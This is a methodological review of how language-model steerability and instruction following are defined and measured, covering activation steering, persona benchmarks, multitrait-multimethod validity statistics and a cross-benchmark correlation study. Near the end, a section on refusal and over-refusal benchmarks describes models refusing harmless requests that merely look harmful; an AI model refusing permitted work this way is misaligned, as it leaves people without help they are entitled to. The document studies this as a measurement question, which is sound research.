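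The best of the 13 models got about 65% right. Chen and colleagues compare this with 81% for human experts, but the 81% seems to come from a kappa of 0.815 between people's answers and GPT-4o's. Kappa is not a percentage of correct answers, so the gap between models and people is unclear. The answer key for each community is also based on GPT-4o's output, which could favour models that resemble GPT-4o.

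Scores on STEER-BENCH also depend on what a model learned in training. The two Claude models did best when the prompt named the forum without giving examples, whereas Mistral 7B relied heavily on the examples. A model trained on no text from r/Childfree could follow an instruction to answer as that forum would and still answer wrongly because it lacks information about the forum's views. Results also vary by subject. On questions about abortion, Qwen2.5 32B scored 81% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 28%, while nearly every model did well on diet.

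Sorensen and colleagues, who developed a training method called Spectrum Tuning, also define steerability using examples, but they say a steerable model should match the distribution of answers in those examples. If 70% of the people in the examples prefer tea and 30% prefer coffee, a model that always answers "tea" gives the most likely answer each time but gets the distribution wrong.

### Changing a model's internal activations

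Some researchers steer models without using the prompt. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. In activation steering, a researcher adds another list of numbers, the steering vector, to these activations to push the output towards a concept such as enthusiasm. In a common method called DiffMean, the steering vector v is the average activation on texts that show the concept minus the average on texts that don't. The researcher replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the push.

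Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tested steering on three small models with 150 concepts, 50 prompts and many steering strengths, producing 1.4 million outputs. They count an output as a success if it shows the concept and still answers the prompt coherently. An output fails if the steering is too weak for the concept to appear or so strong that the answer becomes incoherent. One over-steered answer to "What is machine learning?" consisted entirely of emojis. Success rates ranged from 11% to 23% depending on the model and method. These rates appear to average over all the strengths, including many that were bound to fail, so they understate the success rate at a well-chosen strength.

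The success rate also depended on the kind of concept. Steering toward surface features, such as emojis or capital letters, succeeded 7% to 15% of the time, while steering toward discourse features, such as asking a clarifying question, succeeded 13% to 30% of the time. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) also found that success varies widely by concept and tends to be higher when the activations for texts with and without the concept are well separated.

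One would expect nearly the opposite from instruction following, where "write in capital letters" is among the easiest requests. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) compared the two kinds of steering directly. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of detail, for example expressing enthusiasm, doing so through celebratory emphasis, and using the word "hooray". GPT-4.1 mini scored each output from 0 to 4 for the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is low if any one of them is low.

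The table gives average overall scores for Gemma 2 9B. RePS is a method that learns the steering vector from data.

| Method | General aim | Specific word or marker |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by prompt | about 3.0 | about 3.0 |
| DiffMean | 2.76 | 0.07 |
| RePS | 2.94 | 1.72 |

Gemma reliably used a word when prompted to, but almost never when steered towards it with DiffMean. A score for activation steering is therefore a poor guide to how a model responds to a typed request. The difference does not show that Gemma has one ability and lacks another, because the vectors may be poor at carrying such precise information.

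The separate scores in these tests also show that a model can express the concept it is steered toward while largely failing to follow the instruction. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), a small model called Pythia, steered with DiffMean, scored 1.11 for concept but only 0.15 for instruction and 0.03 for fluency. A model whose pretraining prepared it for this kind of control scored 1.31, 1.79 and 0.97 on the same measures. The two models would have looked similar on a benchmark that reported only the concept score.

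### Whether the definitions share a core

All of these definitions involve a target, a way of pushing the model towards it and a measure of the result, but they differ on all three.

| Source | How someone steers | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | Describes changes to a text | The output is close to the goal on every attribute |
| *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* | Writes up to five prompts | The output resembles something the model made before |
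| Miehling and colleagues | Adds statements about a persona | The answers move far from the model's normal ones |
| Chen and colleagues | Names a community or shows its answers | The model picks the community's answers |
| Sorensen and colleagues | Shows examples from a distribution | The outputs match the distribution |
| Fan and colleagues | Adds a vector to the activations | The output shows the concept and still answers the prompt |
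| Xu and colleagues | Writes a prompt or adds a vector | The concept, instruction and fluency scores are all high |

The definitions roughly share the idea that a steerable model changes its output in the way someone intends. That is weak evidence that they measure one construct. A model could pick a community's answers but be unable to make a text slightly harder to read, and the one-output model would score perfectly on one definition and very badly on most of the others.

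Correlations across models would be better evidence than arguments like these, but none of these studies appears to report how its scores relate to those from another definition. The published results cannot be used to estimate the correlations either, because the studies have too few models in common. The rewriting test and the headline task share only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and the rewriting test and the persona test share only two versions of Llama 8B. A comparison of two models can only show whether both tests rank the two in the same order.

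The effect of model size weakly suggests that these definitions of steerability measure different things. On STEER-BENCH, larger models in a family usually score higher, and Miehling and colleagues also found larger models more steerable. In the rewriting test, size reduced miscalibration but barely changed steering error or side effects. If all three evaluations measured the same ability, we would expect size to help in each, although the studies cover different models and use different scoring scales.

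### Whether steering by prompt is just instruction following

Activation steering clearly differs from instruction following because it uses no instruction. The dispute is about whether steering by prompt, which is how most users steer, differs from it too.

There is a simple argument that instruction following and steerability are the same construct. "Make this harder to read but no more formal" is an instruction, and a model that makes the text more formal has disobeyed it. Chang and colleagues explicitly told models to change nothing else, so the side effects they found violated the instructions. Their mathematics also supports this argument, because they write both scores as versions of one formula, which averages a penalty for missing users' goals. Instruction-following tests use an all-or-nothing penalty and a fairly small set of goals, while the steerability test uses distance as the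 penalty and samples goals evenly. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, those look like differences of method, not trait.

The SteerEval results also fit this view. Prompting worked about as well for "express enthusiasm", which sounds like steering, as for "use the word 'hooray'", which could be an IFEval item. Chen and colleagues take the milder position that instruction following is the most basic form of steerability, and that role-play, personalisation and adopting a community's norms are more advanced.

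A request phrased as an instruction can test an ability other than instruction following. "Prove this theorem" is an instruction, for example, but it tests mathematical ability. Supporters of a distinction between instruction following and steerability can make the same argument about steering, which they say requires range, degree and the absence of side effects in addition to obedience.

Range is a model's ability to reach unusual targets as well as common ones. A model may handle "more formal and longer" well but struggle with "more formal but shorter". Those who consider steerability and instruction following the same construct can reply that testing range only requires a broader sample of instructions. That seems right for range alone, since any instruction-following benchmark could include rare combinations.

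Degree is harder to dismiss. A user who types "keep it short" might want two sentences or two paragraphs, and both would pass a check for shortness. *DIAL* (2026) therefore defines a steerable model as one that gives users numerical control over how strongly it follows an instruction. Its training method starts from two sets of probabilities for the next token, one with the instruction in the prompt and one without. It combines them as

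p(α) ∝ p(without)^(1−α) × p(with)^α

At α = 1 the model responds as it would to an ordinary prompt. Lower values weaken the effect of the instruction and higher values strengthen it, though the text starts to lose coherence above 2. On this definition, steerability is control over how strongly the model follows an instruction, so it is closely related to instruction following but not the same. A user can sometimes specify a degree in the prompt, for instance by asking for 50 words, but it is much harder to specify how strongly the model should "write like Shakespeare".

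*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* puts the most emphasis on the absence of side effects. *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models* attributes models' poor steerability to side effects and warns that progress in instruction following "may not necessarily translate to steerability". Users rarely list everything that should stay the same. Someone who asks for a more cheerful letter expects the meeting date in it to remain unchanged, but a benchmark that checks only the stated request will not detect an altered date. One could widen the definition of instruction following to include such unspoken expectations, but it would then cover far more than IFEval and similar tests measure.

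Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the argument about unspoken expectations with *AgentPersonaBench*, a benchmark that gives a model a long profile of an imaginary person and then an everyday task that never mentions the trait under test. For example, the profile may include a vegan diet among hundreds of other details, and the task may be to order dinner. The model passes if everything it orders is vegan. They argue that earlier tests state the desired behaviour in the prompt, whereas a persona "is not an operational command". The model has to notice which detail matters and act on it.

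The benchmark has 2,460 tasks covering 867 traits, presented as surveys, chats, websites and desktop apps. Of 20 recent models, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed the most tasks, 84.7%. GPT-6 Astra passed between 80% and 89% of 140 matched scenarios in each of the four forms, but only 64% in all four. That is a smaller drop than if success in each form were independent of success in the others, which would give about 52%.

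Huang and colleagues also say that sticking to a persona is largely independent of general competence. Some of their cases support this. Given a persona who distrusts social media, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 set up a new device without trouble but installed photo-sharing and public feed apps. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model, chose a private notes app and a weather app, and passed. But the overall scores suggest a closer connection. In both generations of OpenAI models tested, the models that cost more to run scored higher, from 59.8% for GPT-6 Luna to 82.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Without each model's scores on ordinary tasks, it isn't possible to say how independent persona adherence is from competence.

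Inferring what a profile implies may also be part of instruction following. FollowBench already tests whether a model takes background facts into account. Still, acting on an implied preference seems to require an ability that keeping to a word limit does not. That ability could be part of steerability, a harder kind of instruction following, or a separate skill of inference. The answer depends on whether models that are good at one of these are also good at the others.

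## How to test whether two benchmarks measure different traits

A single correlation between two benchmarks cannot show whether steerable models also follow instructions well, because every score depends partly on the test's method. Campbell and Fiske called a test a "trait-method unit" for this reason.

Scores can depend more on the method of measurement than on the trait being measured. In a 1937 study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, Anderson measured animals' hunger and thirst with two devices, an obstruction box and an activity wheel. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated at .87, about as strongly as either correlated with itself on a retest. Hunger on the wheel correlated at only .48 with hunger in the box. Someone using only the wheel might have concluded that hunger and thirst were a single drive.

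### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A matrix could cross two traits, instruction following and steerability, with two scoring methods, a rule-based program and a language model acting as judge. The program would count words or commas to score instruction following and use formulas for reading difficulty and formality to score steerability. The judge would read the answers and decide whether they did what the user asked. Each model would then have four scores, and comparing each pair of scores across models would give six correlations. The numbers below are invented.

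| Invented correlations | Instruction following, program | Steerability, program | Instruction following, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerability, program | 0.70 | | |
| Instruction following, judge | 0.60 | 0.45 | |
| Steerability, judge | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements for such a matrix, listed in the next table. The first concerns convergent validity, and the other three concern discriminant validity.

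| Requirement | Invented matrix | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for the same trait by different methods correlate well above zero | 0.60 and 0.55 | Met |
| They correlate more strongly than scores that share neither trait nor method | 0.60 and 0.55 against 0.50 and 0.45 | Met, narrowly |
| They correlate more strongly than scores that share a method but not a trait | 0.60 and 0.55 against 0.70 and 0.75 | Not met |
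| The traits relate to one another in the same pattern under every method | Two traits make only one pair, so there is no pattern | No test possible |

The invented scores contain a lot of method variance. Different traits correlate at 0.70 or 0.75 when scored by the same method, but at only 0.45 or 0.50 when scored by different methods. Campbell and Fiske attribute a gap like this to the method, provided the tests are about equally reliable.

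Failing this requirement does not rule out two traits. Campbell and Fiske thought most tests of individual differences would fail it. They gave more weight to comparisons among scores from different methods, and in those comparisons the invented traits do separate slightly. They also doubted that researchers could usually show more than "relative validity", meaning that measures of a trait share something beyond what their methods have in common.

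Having only part of a matrix can be worse than having none, because the missing correlations might change the conclusion. In 1957, Burwen and Campbell measured people's attitudes towards their fathers, bosses and peers, once by interview and once with a checklist of traits. In the interviews, attitudes towards fathers and bosses correlated at .64, as one would expect if people had a single attitude towards authority. When one attitude came from the interview and the other from the checklist, the correlations were only .19 and .08. A correlation between IFEval and one steerability benchmark would also be only part of a matrix, so it could mislead in the same way.

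### One number for the whole matrix

Comparing correlations pair by pair becomes tedious in a large matrix, and a few pairs will usually break the rules by chance. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT), which marketing researchers introduced in 2015, reduces the comparison to one number. For traits A and B it is

HTMT = (mean correlation between measures of A and measures of B) / √(mean correlation among measures of A × mean correlation among measures of B)

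A ratio near 1 means that measures of different traits agree about as well as measures of the same trait. Researchers usually want a value below 0.85, or below 0.90 if the two concepts are closely related.

In the invented matrix, the four correlations between instruction following and steerability average 0.60. Dividing by √(0.60 × 0.55), or 0.574, gives an HTMT of 1.04, so the two labels appear to name one trait. Leaving out the two pairs that share a method lowers the cross-trait average to 0.475 and the HTMT to 0.83, which is below both cut-offs for treating the traits as distinct.

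The lower figure is fairer. Each trait has one score from the program and one from the judge, so the denominator contains only pairs with different methods. Adding same-method pairs to the numerator alone inflates the ratio. The value of 1.04 is also suspicious because HTMT estimates the correlation between the two traits, and a true correlation cannot exceed 1.

Using geometric means does not solve the problem. Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler (2021) proposed them in HTMT2 because HTMT assumes that every measure of a trait reflects it equally well, which is unlikely in most studies. On the invented matrix, HTMT2 is 1.02 with all the pairs and 0.83 without those that share a method.

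Published tests of the two labels confound the label with the scoring method, because the two groups of benchmarks are usually scored differently. Two benchmarks with the same label are therefore more likely to share a method than two with different labels.

In the invented example, sharing a method adds about 0.25 to a correlation, so two program-scored benchmarks of instruction following should correlate at about 0.85, and two judge-scored benchmarks of steerability at about 0.80. A program-scored benchmark of instruction following and a judge-scored benchmark of steerability correlate at 0.50. The HTMT is therefore 0.50/√(0.85 × 0.80), or 0.61, which makes the two labels look clearly distinct. But this design would give an HTMT of about 0.70 even if both labels named the same trait. Trait and method are confounded (they vary together), so no formula can separate their effects afterwards.

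Trochim suggests a less demanding approach, which is to leave methods out of the matrix and repeat the study later with different methods. That could work here, but only if the later studies use different scoring.

The scoring method may also be a trait in its own right rather than a nuisance. Campbell and Fiske accepted that one researcher's method can be another's trait. They rearranged the data on social intelligence to treat memory, comprehension and vocabulary as the traits and social or abstract content as the method. Comprehension and vocabulary then showed some validity of their own. If "passes a program's checks" and "satisfies a judge" are the traits in the invented matrix, their HTMT is 0.72, so the two ways of scoring look more distinct than the two labels. Real data could plausibly show the same pattern, because compliance with checkable constraints and general answer quality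 already look like separate constructs.

### Random error and the number of factors

Random error makes two tests look more different than they are. A test's reliability is the agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing in nearly the same way. For a benchmark, a researcher could write two equivalent sets of prompts and correlate the models' scores on them. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

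corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Suppose two benchmarks have a moderate correlation of 0.60 and reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.60. The corrected correlation is 0.60/√(0.80 × 0.60), or 0.87, which falls between the two usual cut-offs.

In *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, Rönkkö and Cho (2022) say that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough for them to count as measuring different things. They also prove that the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) is a version of the same correction, so agreement between HTMT and the corrected correlation is not independent evidence.

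The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If the same judge scores both benchmarks and favours long answers, it will favour them again on a second set of prompts, so the reliabilities will look high and the bias will stay in the corrected correlation. Underestimating the reliabilities makes the corrected correlation too high. With reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.50 in the example, it would be an impossible 1.10.

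Confirmatory factor analysis estimates the correlation between the traits directly. The researcher decides in advance which scores belong to which latent factor, and software finds the loadings and the factor correlation that best reproduce the data. To compare one factor with two, the researcher fits the model again with the factor correlation fixed at 1, or with the two factors merged. A chi-square test then shows whether the fit has worsened by more than would be expected by chance. If it hasn't, one factor is enough to explain the scores. The test can give the wrong result if the researcher fixes the covariance at 1 without also setting both factors' variances to 1, a mistake that Rönkkö and Cho suspect is fairly common.

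Merging factors was the most popular technique in the three journals that Rönkkö and Cho reviewed. In the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, 43 of the 73 studies that assessed discriminant validity used it. Every study in the review treated the result as yes or no, which is poor practice because the result depends heavily on the amount of data. A very large study could reject a single-factor model when the true correlation between the factors is 0.98, and a small one could fail to reject it when the correlation is 0.70. A confidence interval for the factor correlation is more informative.

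Including a third trait makes the comparison stricter. If instruction following and steerability are one trait, they must correlate equally with mathematical ability, or with anything else. Merging the two factors into one also tests this.

These models still don't account for the scoring method unless the researcher adds a factor for each method, which is often impractical. The invented matrix has six correlations, but a model with two trait factors and two method factors has ten unknowns: eight loadings, a correlation between the traits and a correlation between the methods. Many different solutions would therefore fit equally well. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that even with larger matrices, such models often fail to reach a solution or give impossible results such as negative variances. This happens even with simulated data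 built to suit the models.

Their alternative is to use several measures for every combination of trait and method. Each combination gets its own latent factor, which removes random error. The researcher then applies Campbell and Fiske's comparisons to the correlations among these factors, and uses standard errors to check whether a difference between two groups of correlations could be due to chance. Marsh and colleagues demonstrated this with data from 18,047 students on five constructs, such as interest and achievement, in each of five school subjects.

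### Language models as test-takers

Studies that compare language models usually include a few dozen. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.60 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.80. The usual calculation converts r to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which is 0.693 here, adds and subtracts 1.96/√(25 − 3), and converts the two results back to correlations. Every correlation in the invented matrix lies inside that interval. With 53 models, the number that Desai and colleagues used, the interval would be about 0.39 to 0.75. Narrowing it to about 0.1 on either side of 0.60 takes around 160 models.

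Whether two traits are distinct depends on differences between correlations, which are also hard to establish. In the invented matrix, the program's score for instruction following correlates at 0.60 with the judge's score for the same trait and at 0.50 with the judge's score for steerability. With 25 models, a gap of this size could easily be chance, according to a standard test for two correlations that share a score. The gap would need about 130 models to be significant at the usual 5% level.

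All these calculations treat the models as independent, but many are not. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and other developers build further versions from the same pretrained model. In the extreme case, 25 models from five families whose members behaved identically would amount to five data points, and the interval around the correlation of 0.60 would run from −0.60 to 0.97. Real families are less uniform, so the true uncertainty lies between that for five independent models and that for 25. One way to account for this is to recalculate the correlation many times, drawing whole families at random instead of single models, and see how much it varies.

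Models also differ in size far more than the students in one school year differ in ability. If each of the four invented scores correlates at 0.6 with model size, removing the effect of size changes a correlation r to (r − 0.36)/0.64, so 0.60 becomes 0.38 and 0.45 becomes 0.14. The HTMT without same-method pairs falls from 0.83 to 0.54.

Both figures are correct, but the higher one describes a mix of small and large models, while the lower one describes models of similar size. Someone who wants to know whether a model that follows instructions well for its size is also easy to steer for its size needs the lower figure. But many developers do not publish their models' sizes. Adjusting for a general capability score instead is risky, because most benchmark tasks include instructions, so the adjustment could remove part of the trait under study.

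The choice of test-taker also matters. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) had 37 models fill in workplace questionnaires while posing as real employees, so each data point was a persona rather than a model. The answers were too consistent, and the paper warns that this makes statistics such as HTMT look better than the human data would justify. A persona test of steerability that treats simulated people as its sample would have the same problem, and it would show how traits vary among personas, not among models.

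### Predictions about other abilities

A correlation between two labels is hard to interpret until someone defines each label. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a nomological network, a web of expected relations with other constructs and observable behaviour. Trochim notes that the idea came without a practical method, and the multitrait-multimethod matrix was partly an attempt to supply one.

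Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that the nomological account is the best available for language models. Denny Borsboom's rival account requires that a construct exist and cause the scores, which is hard to show for something like reasoning in a model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane instead ask whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Freiesleben objects that their approach gives little help in working out what the construct is. That objection is strong here because researchers disagree so widely about what steerability means.

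Freiesleben illustrates the nomological approach with reasoning. The researcher writes down the network before building any test, borrowing from a theory of human intelligence. In that theory, reasoning consists of narrower tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, and is related to other broad abilities. The researcher then builds a benchmark for each narrow task and checks that its items are representative and that its results agree with those of other benchmarks for the same task. A weighted average of these benchmarks gives a reasoning score, which should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence. If these predictions fail, the researcher must change either the benchmarks or the network.

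A theory that treats instruction following and steerability as distinct constructs should predict that they relate differently to other abilities. For example, if instruction following depends on keeping track of many demands, it should correlate strongly with tests of memory for details in a long prompt. If steerability depends on fine control of style, it should correlate more with the ability to tell which of two similar texts is more formal. If both related to everything else in the same way, they would be a single construct, even if their definitions sounded different.

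Freiesleben notes that such networks are easier to test on models than on people, because running more benchmarks on the same model is cheap. But he acknowledges that the borrowed theory is about human cognition, and someone would have to work out where instruction following and steerability belong in it. Predictions of zero correlation are also unrealistic for models, so researchers should predict which correlations will be larger.

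When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the benchmark, the theory or both. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, since benchmark design is still immature. But that advice could protect a favoured view from any evidence. For example, someone convinced that steerability is distinct from instruction following could blame poor benchmarks for every high correlation between the two. Researchers could make this harder by publishing their predictions and the quality checks for each benchmark before collecting any scores.

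### A proposed matrix for language models

*Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a multitrait-multimethod framework for language models. It treats each output as a point in a space, and its methods are ways of changing the prompt, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or assigning a persona. One of its nine metrics measures the consistency of a model judge. The other eight measure distances, widths or coverage in the space, and fall under three dimensions: how unstable the outputs are, where they lie, and how much of the space they cover. Steerability occupies one cell of the framework's matrix, measured as the distance from a target when the prompt assigns a persona.

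Steerability tests would improve if they averaged a model's positions over several paraphrases before measuring the distance to the target, as the framework does. This would separate a model that consistently misses in one direction from one whose positions scatter widely around the target. Both could have the same average steering error on single prompts.

The proposal does not show that its dimensions are distinct. Sakhawat and colleagues call them orthogonal, which in statistics means uncorrelated, but they report no correlations of their own across models. They cite another study's correlation of −0.41 between political slant and the range of viewpoints a model covers, which belong to two of the dimensions they call orthogonal. Some of the metrics are also linked by their formulas. The score for divergence between languages is divided by the score for instability under paraphrasing, so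 if two models diverge equally between languages, the less stable one gets the lower divergence score. Campbell and Fiske allowed distinct traits to be correlated and required only that the pattern of correlations stay the same across methods.

The matrix has no row for instruction following, which may not fit the framework. The framework requires that a small change in a text produce only a small change in its position, so Sakhawat and colleagues exclude arithmetic and computer code, where one character can reverse the result. An instruction to avoid commas has the same problem, because a single comma turns a pass into a failure.

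### What benchmark designers usually check

Bean and colleagues found that benchmark papers often lack evidence of validity. Their 29 reviewers examined 445 benchmarks from six machine learning and language processing conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with benchmarks of similar phenomena | 35.2% |
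| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

47.8% of the definitions concerned a phenomenon whose meaning researchers dispute. The percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

The 35.2% figure overstates how often researchers test discriminant validity, because the reviewers asked about comparisons with benchmarks of *similar* phenomena. Those comparisons can show that a benchmark agrees with similar ones, but not that it differs from benchmarks of other phenomena. Scoring is also an obstacle, because 40.7% of the benchmarks used only exact matching, and a benchmark with one scoring method cannot by itself separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method.

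Bean and colleagues recommend separately measuring skills that could distort a score, such as following a required format. A steerability benchmark could do this by first checking whether each model obeys simple requests in the same format.

### What a crossed study would need

A study that crossed both labels with both scoring methods would first need one definition for each label. It could reasonably define instruction following as meeting explicit constraints, and steerability as moving a text to a target on several attributes without changing the others. Adopting a persona could be an additional trait, but including it in steerability would make the comparison less clear.

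| | Instruction following | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Does the answer have under 400 words and no commas? | Do the formulas place the rewrite close enough to the target on every attribute? |
| Model judge | Does the answer give two examples and address a beginner? | Is the rewrite harder to read by about the right amount, and otherwise unchanged? |

All four cells in this table use pass-or-fail scoring, so that both traits are scored on the same scale. The study could also repeat the analysis, scoring every cell by how far each answer misses its target. For example, a 450-word answer misses a 400-word limit by 50 words.

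The program and the judge should score answers to different prompts. Otherwise, an answer that is bad by chance lowers both scores and makes the two methods appear to agree more than they do. The study should use a judge from outside the model families under test, or several judges. Either way, people should check a sample of the verdicts. The study should also use new types of constraints, as IFBench did in 2025.

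Mathematics would make a good third trait because a program can check the final answer and a judge can assess the working. With three traits, researchers can test whether the pattern of correlations stays the same under both methods, and whether instruction following and steerability correlate equally with mathematics. Each of the six combinations of trait and method needs at least two benchmarks so that the analysis can separate random error from the effects of trait and method.

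About 160 independent models would be enough to estimate a single correlation fairly well. Because models are not independent, the study should include as many developers as possible, resample whole model families when calculating confidence intervals, and report results with and without an adjustment for model size. It should also set its criteria for distinctness in advance. For example, it could count the labels as distinct if the whole 95% interval for the corrected correlation lies below 0.85, as practically the same if the whole interval lies above 0.90, and as undecided otherwise.

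With 160 models, six combinations, two benchmarks per combination and 300 prompts per benchmark, the study would need 576,000 answers. That number is manageable, since Fan and colleagues generated more than twice as many.

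## What correlations between benchmarks show

Without such a crossed study, the best evidence comes from benchmarks with other labels. In September 2026, Desai and colleagues compared 11 labels, including reasoning, bias and refusal, to see whether benchmarks with different labels rank models differently. None of their 56 benchmarks tests instruction following or steerability, so their results apply to those two labels only by analogy. The few direct comparisons that exist cover very few models.

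### How the study worked

Desai and colleagues ran 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks on 53 models from 31 families. They grouped benchmarks whose creators said they measured similar things. For older benchmarks, they mostly reused the categories of HELM, an earlier collection of tests. Some of the groups are broad, such as "Reasoning", which covers competition mathematics, law school admission questions and deciding whether two database records describe the same thing.

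They then removed eight benchmarks. On four, the best model beat the median model by less than 5% of the scale, so the scores did little to distinguish better models from worse ones. On the other four, scores depended on how models formatted their answers. One of these, bAbI, came with an instruction to reply with a single word, but 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words, such as "west north". A model that obeyed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 of the models scored zero on all 52.

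Removing those four benchmarks took out the results that depended most visibly on instruction following. Instruction following probably still affects the remaining results a little, because most benchmarks with fixed answers used a system prompt such as "Respond only with 'A' or 'B'". When Desai and colleagues tested one small model without such a prompt or any examples, they could score almost none of its answers.

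The main analysis used rank correlations between the remaining 48 benchmarks. For each label, it compared the average correlation for pairs of benchmarks that share the label with the average for pairs that don't. The confidence intervals came from resampling whole model families.

The second analysis used answers to individual questions, which were available in a suitable form for 37 benchmarks. It relied on item response theory, which predicts whether a model will get a question right from the model's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

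P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues fitted this formula twice, once with a single θ per model and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. Suppose a model's abilities are 1.5 on one benchmark and −0.5 on the other, and every question has a difficulty of 0. The two-ability version predicts that the model will answer 82% of the questions correctly on the first benchmark and 38% on the second. The one-ability version predicts about 60% on both.

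They hid a fifth of the answers, fitted both versions to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given a higher probability of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The increase in AUC from using two abilities shows how much the two benchmarks differ.

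| Pair of benchmarks | Increase in AUC from two abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

### Labels that rank models alike

The benchmarks do not separate reasoning from knowledge. Using two abilities instead of one helps less when a knowledge benchmark is paired with a reasoning benchmark than when two reasoning benchmarks are paired. The rank correlations are consistent with this. With summarization excluded, the average correlation between capability benchmarks is the same to two decimal places whether or not they share a label.

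Only summarization was distinct from the other capability labels, possibly because of how it was scored. Its two benchmarks are the only ones in the study scored with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary.

Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability, which could make all capability benchmarks look alike. This is a serious problem for interpreting the size of the correlations, but less so for comparing them. If every benchmark depended equally on general ability, controlling for it would reduce all the correlations by the same formula, and two equal averages would stay equal. A hidden difference between reasoning and knowledge could emerge only if some benchmarks depended on general ability more than others. That is quite possible, so the result does not prove that reasoning and knowledge are one ability, although the raw scores give no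 reason to treat them as two.

The broad labels are another problem. If "reasoning" includes benchmarks that have little to do with one another, the average correlation within the label falls, and the label looks less distinct than a narrower one might. The same would happen to "instruction following" if a study grouped AlpacaEval, which measures a judge's preferences, with IFEval.

### Refusal and over-refusal

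Refusal benchmarks give credit for declining harmful requests, so a model that refuses everything gets full marks. Researchers therefore created over-refusal benchmarks, which give credit for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on one kind tend to do badly on the other, with an average correlation of −0.42. Using two abilities instead of one improves the predictions by 0.062 for this pair, more than for any other pair of labels.

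Part of that gain may come from the negative correlation itself. In the version with one ability, more ability always means better scores on both benchmarks, so it cannot represent a single trait such as caution, which raises one score and lowers the other. Desai and colleagues reversed the scores of privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks for this reason when they compared them with capability benchmarks, but they mention no reversal for refusal and over-refusal. A correlation of −0.42 is far from −1, which suggests that caution is not the whole explanation, although random error would also weaken the correlation.

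The confidence interval for the 0.062 (0.060 to 0.064) understates the real uncertainty. The researchers resampled the questions but kept the same models, so the interval does not reflect how much the result would change with different models.

The two kinds of analysis can also disagree. CALM, a bias benchmark, has a rank correlation of 0.57 with EntityMatching, a reasoning benchmark. But using two abilities instead of one for that pair improves the predictions by 0.063, about as much as for refusal and over-refusal. Two benchmarks can therefore rank models similarly even when a single ability describes the models' answers poorly.

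### The influence of scoring

Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Their average correlation was 0.29 lower than the average for capability benchmarks with the same label. One reason is visible in the bias benchmarks, several of which score race and gender separately. Desai and colleagues compared the correlation between race and gender scores from one benchmark with the correlation between scores for the same group, such as gender, from two benchmarks. The first was higher by an average of 0.72. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, scores for the same group from different benchmarks must have had an average correlation of 0.28 or less. The rankings therefore depended much more on which benchmark was used than on whether the score concerned race or gender.

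In another analysis, they tested whether a shared label or a shared scoring format better predicted how alike two benchmarks were. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that must match a reference exactly, and free answers scored by a model judge. In a regression with both predictors, the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they distinguished only between judge scoring and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for label fell to −0.058.

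These numbers probably overstate the effect of format. The analysis covered benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and all the judge-scored ones test refusal. Only one refusal benchmark, a multiple-choice version of SG-Bench, uses a different format. The regression therefore has very little data with which to separate the effect of judge scoring from the effect of testing refusal. The results hardly changed when a second judge rescored four of the benchmarks, so the choice of judge is not the problem.

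The multiple-choice version of SG-Bench is the most informative case. It resembled other multiple-choice benchmarks more than it resembled the other refusal benchmarks, and it correlated at 0.50 with the law school questions. But the format also changes the task, since picking the safer of two options may require a model to recognise a harmful answer, while the other refusal tests require it to decline to write one.

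### Benchmarks with the wrong label

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks were mislabeled. They took a benchmark's average correlation with the benchmarks under a rival label, ignoring signs, and subtracted its average correlation with the other benchmarks under its own label. A positive result means the benchmark fits the rival label better.

| Benchmark | Own label | Rival label | Result (95% interval) |
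|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ accuracy | Bias | Reasoning | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) |
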